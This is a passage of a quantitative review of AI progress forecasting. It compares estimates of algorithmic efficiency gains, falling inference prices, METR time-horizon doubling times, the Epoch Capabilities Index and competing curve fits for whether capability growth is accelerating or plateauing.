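Training methods have also improved, which operation counts don't measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated this improvement from more than 200 results on standard text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. It started with a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. It then multiplied each of these by an efficiency factor that grows over time, and fitted the growth rates. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8 to 5.3).

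The method assumed that efficiency improves at a constant exponential rate, so the result is an average and gives little evidence that the rate was constant. The interval is also very wide for a forecast, since after five years its low and high ends imply gains of about 20-fold and 4,000-fold.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached a similar estimate with a different method. They measured how fast METR's time horizon grew, worked out how much of that growth extra training compute could explain, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 37-fold. This estimate includes improvements made after the main training run, which text-prediction tests miss.

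Algorithmic efficiency may not grow at a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations in small training runs and searched the literature for others. Together, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, while the earlier method implied about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch to the Transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

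The figures in the first section imply that this advantage grew roughly as compute to the power 0.42. If this relation continued, 5-fold annual growth in compute would by itself nearly double the measured efficiency gain each year. The relation may well not continue, because the largest models now use about ten billion times as much compute as those small experiments. But to the extent that it does, slower growth in compute would also slow the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would underestimate the slowdown in effective compute growth.

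### The falling price of a given score

Algorithmic progress also makes trained models cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. This cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. What a dollar buys has therefore grown at a continuous rate of about 2.6 a year, roughly twice as fast as DNA sequencing costs fell between 2007 and 2013.

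Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score at 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). The price fell 750-fold, equivalent to more than 80-fold a year.

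Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reviews one study in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. In another study it reviews, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but 3.2-fold on a second. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, uses a different index and estimates that prices fell about 30-fold over the previous year and that the decline was accelerating. Because the rates vary so much between tests and performance levels, an apparent change in the rate may come from a change in what people are measuring.

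Forecasters also cannot treat the 13-fold figure as the growth of algorithmic efficiency in training, because part of it comes from hardware. Chips deliver about 1.5 times more performance per dollar each year. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much use. Together these would account for a fall of about 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 5 would have to come from elsewhere, such as lower profit margins and smaller models that perform as well as older large ones.

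### Time horizons if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues used the link between compute and time horizons to ask what a slowdown in compute would do to capability. Their model has two equations. In the first, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of effective compute:

g(horizon) = ε × (g(compute) + g(algorithms))

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. In the second, developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. New ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, so algorithms improve steadily only while compute for experiments keeps growing. In the long run,

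g(algorithms) = r × g(compute)

where r measures how much algorithmic progress each unit of growth in compute buys. Substituting this into the first equation gives

g(horizon) = ε(1 + r) × g(compute)

Under this model, if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in the same family share nearly the same algorithms. They estimated ε at 0.45, so doubling the training compute makes the horizon about 1.4 times longer. After a correction for models that had too little training data for their size, a single slope explained about 95% of the variation within families, though the relation flattened slightly for the largest models. They call the evidence broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive,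 because it comes from only two families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

The projection is based on OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending, which the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. In the projection, compute grows at nearly its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. The table compares the results with a simple extension of METR's trend.

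| Target | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the doublings happen after the slowdown. The delay also depends heavily on whether the forecast includes the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. When Whitfill and colleagues included it, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven.

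Compute and the horizon both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, so past trends alone cannot show whether compute drives the horizon. The same problem arises with Moore's and Wright's laws. More recent data also fit the model badly. If the horizon's doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four, as several estimates in the first section suggest, the model implies that compute growth rose from about 4-fold to about 11-fold a year. However, OpenAI's compute was still growing about 4-fold a year in 2025. Developers may have found better uses for compute, such as training AI systems to reason at length, but in that case the relation between compute and the horizon is less stable than the projection requires.

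The main objection is that the second equation treats compute as the only limit on algorithmic research. It therefore assumes that AI systems cannot speed up progress by doing researchers' work. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and also tried a version that includes human researchers. In that version, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute cut the growth rate of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

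With the values used in that version, if compute growth fell from 4-fold to 2-fold a year, total research labour, human and artificial, would have to grow nearly 7-fold a year to keep the horizon growing at its old pace. No company could hire people that fast, so AI systems would have to supply most of the increase. The calculation assumes that extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.

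## Measured doubling times of AI capability, 2019 to 2026

Whitfill and colleagues started their projection from the measured growth of the time horizon. In March 2025 METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, but by November 2026 the usual estimate was 3.6 months. Newer models account for part of the change, but METR also changed its tasks, and the estimate depends heavily on the trend line's starting year.

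### The seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 on 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of mostly software tasks that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Another seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. The remaining 66 were single steps that take people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these because the longer tasks were too hard to be useful for measuring models from before 2023. The human timings come from more than 800 attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours.

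The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the fitted trend showed horizons doubling every seven months. METR calculated the 95% interval for the doubling time, 171 to 249 days, by repeatedly resampling its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the attempts at each task, and refitting the trend each time. The interval therefore shows how much the result depends on the particular tasks.

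Some early checks supported a constant rate. Without the single-step tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. Horizons at 80% reliability were about five times shorter but grew at a similar pace. On another coding test, SWE-bench Verified, the horizon doubled in less than seven months. Kwa and colleagues suggest that human estimates of how long its easier tasks take may be too low, which would make older models' horizons too short and the growth since then too steep.

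They also remarked that growth might have sped up in 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, or 1.7, 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, though time horizons were well short of the eight hours he had thought possible by then.

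A few months of releases could not establish that the growth rate had risen by 1.0 doublings a year. In the earlier example with eight models in a year, the standard error of the growth rate was 0.54 doublings a year, so a rise of that size would be less than two standard errors even if the old rate were known exactly.

### New models and new tasks

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives new estimates from a larger set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, bringing the total to 228, and corrected the description or human completion time of 53. It also switched to different testing software and remeasured 14 of its 33 models.

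To separate the effect of the new models from that of the new tasks, METR also fitted the trend to its original tasks with all the models released up to November 2025. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, compared with about 210 in the earlier estimate, so the new models alone shortened it by only about two weeks.

With the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days. This is weaker confirmation of the earlier figure than it appears, because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates. Those three models strongly influence a trend line that starts in 2019, since nearly all the others are bunched at its end.

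From 2023 onwards, the doubling time is 165 days on the original tasks (95% interval 129 to 211) and 131 days on the revised ones (107 to 161). Only the first interval includes the long-run figure of 196 days, so the case for a faster recent rate became much stronger when METR changed the tasks.

The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones:

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
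|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | +11% |

The horizon of Opus 4.5 was 54 times as long as that of the first GPT-4 on the original tasks and 91 times as long on the revised tasks, although neither model had changed. METR also changed its testing software, but that explains little of the difference. When METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software, the new software gave longer horizons for two models and shorter horizons for three.

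METR points out that the new doubling time, 131 days, lies within the interval estimated from the original tasks. But that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets share most of their tasks, so the shift is larger than it appears. METR attributes the shift to a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks. If so, the two doubling times measure slightly different things, and the new one isn't simply a correction of the old one.

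### The year in which the line starts

METR also fitted lines to models released since 2024, which gave doubling times of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 days on the revised ones. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 adds 1.1 doublings a year on the original tasks and 1.3 on the revised ones. Switching to the revised tasks adds less, 0.6 with a 2023 start and 0.8 with a 2024 start.

A few of the original measurements show why the starting year matters. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released six months later, reached only 9.2 minutes. Opus 4.5 then reached 289 minutes in November 2025. That is five doublings in the 18 months after GPT-4o, or one every 113 days, but 5.7 doublings in the 32 months after the first GPT-4, or one every 172 days. These figures are close to the fitted doubling times of 109 and 165 days.

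A trend line that starts in 2024 is steep because it begins just after a slow stretch. The growth rate may have risen that year, but a random walk with a constant average rate would also look like this after one slow half-year. In that case, an analyst who started the line at the low point would overestimate the rate. The slow stretch may also explain why Greenblatt's figure for 2024 alone is so much slower than METR's figures for 2024 onwards.

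### Why the newest horizons are so uncertain

METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that it often fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

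The formula from the first section, p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), shows how uncertain a horizon can be when it is estimated from few tasks. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found, β is ln 4/ln 5, or 0.86. Suppose a model attempts 19 tasks of eight hours each and succeeds on 70% of them. Its estimated 50% horizon is then 21 hours. With only 19 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A 60% success rate would imply a horizon of 13 hours, and 80% would imply 40. The 95% range runs from about 8 to 110 hours and extends much further above the estimate than below it.

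Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was one such case. METR's first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to nearly 98, according to Aigazine. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. Two days later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

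Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The set had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably, which left few tasks for measuring its limit. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

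Adding more long tasks does narrow the interval. In January, METR increased their number from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Its lower end is about the same as the central estimate for Opus 4.5, so these two measurements alone aren't enough to determine how much the horizon grew between the two models.

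Uncertainty about one model's horizon has less effect on the estimated doubling time over a longer span. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 came 21 months later. The average doubling time between them was 2.9 months if the horizon of Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, 3.5 months if it was 5.3 hours, and 2.2 months if it was 66 hours. All three are far below seven months, but the comparison again starts from the low point of 2024 and doesn't account for the error in GPT-4o's horizon.

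In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running page of measurements, together with the warning about horizons above 16 hours. The page also listed the recent models Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a horizon. METR doesn't measure every important release, and each measurement usually takes at least one or two weeks.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR updated the series on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

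The length of tasks that AI models can finish, measured by how long they take people, was still growing exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that this length doubled about every 3.6 months (110 days) and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about one working week.

The two figures are consistent. If a working week is 40 hours, the record time horizon rose from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 40 hours with GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. That is 2.9 doublings in about ten months, or one every 3.4 months. The calculation is rough because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks and "about a week" is a round number.

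The table lists the estimates in the order of their publication. A dash means that no interval accompanies the figure here.

| Published | Tasks | Models released | Doubling time in days | 95% interval | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Original | 2019 to early 2025 | about 210 | 171 to 249 | 1.7 |
| August 2025 | Original | 2024 | 185 | – | 2.0 |
| August 2025 | Original | 2025, to August | 135 | – | 2.7 |
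| January 2026 | Original | 2019–2025 | 196 | 162 to 223 | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | Original | 2023–2025 | 165 | 129 to 211 | 2.2 |
| January 2026 | Original | 2024–2025 | 109 | – | 3.4 |
| January 2026 | Revised | 2019–2025 | 196 | – | 1.9 |
| January 2026 | Revised | 2023–2025 | 131 | 107 to 161 | 2.8 |
| January 2026 | Revised | 2024–2025 | 89 | – | 4.1 |
| November 2026 | Longer | Recent models | about 110 | – | 3.3 |

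The November figure lies between the two recent estimates from the revised tasks, 131 and 89 days. It confirms that growth has been much faster than the original seven-month doubling time implied, but gives no evidence that growth has kept accelerating since 2024. A forecast made in January using the 89-day doubling time would have been somewhat too high, while one using seven months would have been far too low. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5's horizon at the seven-month rate gives only about 14 hours by September.

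The difference is also large for longer tasks. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and projected that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. A horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 is just over two doublings short of that, and would reach it in spring 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans affect the growth rate much less than they affect the time horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an outside reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that allowing for uncertainty in these estimates changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Errors that differ between short and long tasks matter more for the growth rate, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that some tenfold steps on METR's scale are much easier than others.

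The trend also describes only work that can be scored automatically. In the November update METR included tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of measurements can't show how fast these abilities are growing. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that models performed worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones but improved at a similar pace on both. Those tasks were still scored automatically, though, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

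### The break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI is a largely separate check because it does not rely on how long tasks take humans. It is also less limited by a shortage of hard tasks, because Ho and colleagues' method lets Epoch AI keep adding harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI estimated the date of a break by fitting the two straight lines described in the first section to the ECI scores. The record score rose by about 8 points a year before the estimated break in April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, those slopes correspond to doubling times of 7.5 months and 4 months, which are nearly the same as METR's first and latest estimates.

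The two series aren't fully independent, because they cover many of the same models and a slow stretch of releases in early 2024 would affect both. But METR's change of tasks can't have caused a rise in the ECI, so the faster recent growth in the time horizon is unlikely to come only from that change.

The date of the break is less certain than the change in slope. Epoch AI's other comparison separates out the reasoning models, the first of which appeared five months after the estimated break. With slopes of 8 and 15, moving the break by five months changes the later scores by about 3 points. Individual models' scores could plausibly be off by that much, so the data probably can't distinguish a break in April from one in September. The April estimate therefore doesn't rule out that reasoning models contributed to the faster growth.

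The index has since continued at about the same slope. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra, the record rose by 16 points in about 13 months, or 14.8 points a year. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol were 2 and 4 points behind Astra, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

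This steady slope contrasts with the acceleration reported in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only one developer, and a later section considers the evidence for it.

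A score for general capability can also hide differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but 164 on the software engineering version, where Fable 5.1 reached 167. The speed-up may also be uneven. Epoch AI found faster growth on three measures that depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them for training. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that gives models no external tools, but that test has only one year of earlier data, so a change in growth rate would be hard to detect.

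Hong's tests of AI models on Epoch AI's own work suggest a similar gap. None of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Forecasting when AI systems will do such work therefore requires a growth rate measured on that work, which neither series provides yet.

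## What different curves fitted to the same data show

The time horizon and the ECI both rose faster after early 2024 than before. That pattern would fit a switch from one constant rate to a higher one, a steadily rising rate, or the steep middle of a curve that is about to level off. Several researchers have fitted these curves to the same measurements to see which ones the data rule out.

The sources use "linear" in different ways. Kwa and colleagues call a trend linear if the horizon grows by the same number of minutes every year. Epoch AI and others fit their curves to the logarithm of the horizon, so their linear trend is constant exponential growth. Below, a straight line always means constant exponential growth.

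### METR's fits to the first six years

Kwa and colleagues fitted three curves to the time horizons of leading models from 2019 to early 2025. Growth by a fixed number of minutes a year fitted badly, and so did a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. A constant exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the data (R² ≥ 0.96).

The simplest hyperbola, y = b/(t0 − t), fits METR's data poorly, but that doesn't rule out other superexponential curves, which can bend much more gently. The hyperbola's growth rate is 1/(t0 − t), so it reaches METR's rate of 1.19 a year only ten months before it becomes infinite. It would have been nearly flat for most of the period, while the actual time horizon grew from seconds to about an hour.

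A high R² is also weak evidence that the growth rate was constant. If the rate doubled halfway through a series with no random scatter, a single straight line through evenly spaced points would still have an R² of 0.97, because the overall rise is much larger than the bend.

Kwa and colleagues considered a double exponential, the milder superexponential curve from the first section. It includes the constant exponential as a limiting case, so it can always fit the data at least as well. They didn't use it because they had only 11 leading models, and the extra parameter would probably have fitted noise. They recommended a formal test for a break if growth stayed faster than it had been before 2024.

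The nearly straight line is at least a real feature of the measurements. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* points out that METR estimates horizons without using release dates, so its method does not build in exponential growth.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2. It fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score or the logarithm of the horizon, and t is the time in years since the first observation.

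| Curve | Formula | Slope over time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Constant within each group of models |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Constant, with at most one change |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
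| Power law | a + b(t + t0)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t0 − t) | Becomes infinite at t0 |

For the time horizon, which is already in logarithms, the exponential in this table is a double exponential in hours.

Epoch AI compared how well the curves predicted data they had not been fitted to. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, predicted everything later, then added one observation and repeated this. The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the ECI and up to January 2024 for the time horizon. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last observation used. Epoch AI chose the six-month limit in advance, as a compromise between the need to test real forecasting and the short span of the data.

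It repeated the comparison with four versions of each dataset. One contained only models that set a new record on release, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, one of which moved gradually from each record to the next so that a burst of releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

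The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the three. The line for reasoning models started higher than the older trend implied and was two to three times as steep.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on this test, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions. If so, the acceleration depends partly on what developers train for.

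To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI compared the curves again after removing one observation at a time or, for the daily series, a tenth of the days. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed on the list of best performers. Epoch AI calls this method approximate and not a formal test. For each of the three accelerating measures, several other accelerating curves also performed well.

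A calculation with the ECI shows why a broken line and a quadratic are so hard to tell apart. Around April 2024, the index's growth rose from roughly 8 points a year to roughly 15. If a line rises at 8 points a year for two years and at 15 for the next two, the best-fitting quadratic differs from it by half a point on average and never by more than 1.3 points, while individual scores could be off by about 3 points. When both curves are extended past the data, they are still only 2.8 points apart after six months, but 13.6 points apart after two years. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the two-year gap is nearly three doublings.

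Epoch AI's test therefore compares the curves' forecasts six months ahead, when they barely differ. Testing forecasts further ahead would distinguish the curves better, but the data series are too short. The ECI test covers less than two years of predictions, or fewer than four separate six-month periods.

The reasoning split also succeeds partly because of hindsight. Epoch AI listed its curves in 2026, after reasoning models had arrived. A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would not have known to draw a second line. The split also doesn't identify the cause, because over the same few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with a checkable result) and more computing power for each answer.

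Epoch AI restricted the six smooth curves on the list to constant or rising slopes, so only the broken line and the reasoning split could have shown a slowdown. The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but it is not a test of whether progress is about to level off.

### The case for a plateau

Ge and colleagues did test for a plateau. Their single logistic curve, with its midpoint in June 2025, matched METR's horizons more closely than METR's own exponential did. They also fitted a model in which two technologies multiply each other:

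h = γ1·b·(1 + γ2·r)

where h is the time horizon, b the capability of the base model and r the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that do not reason. The constants γ1 and γ2 set the scale. In one version, b and r each follow a logistic curve over time, with midpoints in November 2024 and June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

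Ge and colleagues report mean squared errors in the horizon itself. The table gives their square roots, which make sense only as minutes.

| Curve | What it was fitted to | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic | Horizon in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both logistic | Success on individual tasks | 14 minutes |
| METR's constant exponential | Logarithm of the horizon | 18 minutes |
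| Base and reasoning, both flexible curves | Success on individual tasks | 23 minutes |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | Success on individual tasks | 54 minutes |

Only the single logistic curve was fitted to the quantity that the table measures. The model in the last row includes METR's exponential as a special case, so it could have done at least about as well if it had been fitted to that quantity too. Its error is three times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to something else. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, and also because their models have more parameters and they tested every curve on the data used to fit it.

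Measuring errors in minutes also gives the newest models nearly all the weight in the fit. A 20% error is about one minute for GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes, and 27 minutes for GPT-5. Because the fit squares the errors, GPT-5's counts about 650 times as much. Measuring the errors in logarithms gives them equal weight.

A logistic curve steep enough to match the models of 2025 would give GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute in March 2023. That is too low by only about 5 minutes, but by more than a factor of five. The single logistic curve therefore matches 2025 but misses most of the earlier growth, which was the original evidence for an exponential.

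The logistic curve's ceiling allows a sharper test. Ge and colleagues don't state the ceiling, but a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here is 6 June 2025. The forum user tdko quotes METR's horizons for the models on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Doubling these puts the ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

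Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed this ceiling. METR added the model to its running page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, with a horizon of 4.8 hours. Ge and colleagues' sample ends with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The 4.8-hour measurement was too uncertain to refute the ceiling on its own, because its interval extended down to 1.8 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 was much harder to reconcile with the curve. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) put the model's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and tested how far other reasonable methods would lower it. Using only tasks that METR had never published reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other formulas for how success falls with task length reduced it by up to 35%. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce it by up to 60%, which would still leave 4.8 hours. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids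 Won't Save You* lists this forecast first among premature predictions of a plateau, ahead of annual projections that solar installation was about to level off.

The two-part model has done somewhat better, but still not well. Its forecast separates from METR's exponential in July 2026, when doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes gives about 5 hours. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the model's ceiling is roughly 10 hours. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours by September. The seven-month exponential was also too low, giving about 6 hours for that month.

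A version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML has a firmer title, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Taken literally, the title agrees with Epoch AI's finding that a single constant exponential fits the data badly. But the data show growth speeding up, while the paper argues for a slowdown.

### What the theorem shows

Ge and colleagues support the two-part model with a theorem about technologies that multiply each other. Suppose there are k of them and each follows a logistic curve, with midpoints spaced evenly at α, 2α and so on up to kα:

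f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)· … ·σ(x − kα)

where x is time and α is at least 2. The theorem states that f grows like exp(kx) before time zero, that its growth then slows as one technology after another matures, and that after the last midpoint f stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself.

This happens because growth rates add when quantities multiply. Each logistic curve here grows at a rate of nearly 1 well before its midpoint and nearly 0 well after it. The growth rate of f is therefore roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their midpoints. With two technologies, it falls from 2 to 1 to 0.

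In this simplified model, growth can only slow down. Every technology grows at its full rate from the beginning, even before anyone notices it, so a new one can't speed up progress. Yet three of Epoch AI's four measures sped up. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows growth to speed up because reasoning enters as 1 + γ2·r, which stays close to 1 until reasoning matters. The theorem leaves out the 1, so it doesn't describe the fitted model.

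The remaining argument is that progress stops if no new technology replaces the old ones. This is correct, and it is also true of the earlier example of successive S-curves, but it doesn't show when progress would plateau. Ge and colleagues say that predicting whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning will come requires domain knowledge, not curve fitting.

### Four trajectories that fit equally well

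Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted capability and its growth together instead of first estimating each AI model's horizon and then fitting a trend to the estimates. His statistical model resembles the one behind the ECI but applies to individual tasks. It treats a task's difficulty as increasing with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it, and adds a random amount because some two-hour tasks are much harder than others.

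He then modelled capability over time with four different curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results and chances of success about equally well, but their forecasts of when the 50% time horizon will reach each threshold differ widely. The table gives the average forecast date for each threshold, with 95% intervals in brackets.

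| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss uses a time horizon of 125 years as an example of the level at which AI systems might automate coding. The dates predicted by the straight line and the quadratic differ by 10 months for a one-month horizon and by 31 months for a 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none of them accounts for this difference. The intervals would be too narrow even if the curves were correct, because Moss treated the human working times as exactly known.

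He also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values, which the data then narrow. Here the range for the date hardly changed, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law did bend upwards, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown within that family of curves.

The apparent conflict between Moss's results and Epoch AI's comes mostly from the different periods they cover. Epoch AI found that a single rate fits badly from 2023 onwards. Moss's main analysis uses only METR's revised measurements, which he says begin roughly where the trend bends. His straight line fits as well as the accelerating curves, but its doubling time is 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), so it already describes the faster period. He found that the data since the bend are consistent with a constant rate, a rising one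 or a coming plateau.

When Moss added METR's older measurements, the four curves still scored about equally, but the data now had a bend that no single smooth curve followed well. He thought two lines with a break around the time of the first reasoning models would look better, but he did not try fitting them. A METR researcher replied that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit best over the whole period since 2019.

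Later measurements provide a weak test of these curves. Moss probably uses "month" to mean a calendar month of about 730 hours, since a working month of 167 hours would imply that leading models had a horizon of less than an hour at the end of 2025. His straight line would then give about 15 hours in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40. The gap of 1.4 doublings supports the faster curves, but METR had changed its tasks by then, and a record-setting model usually lies above the average trend.

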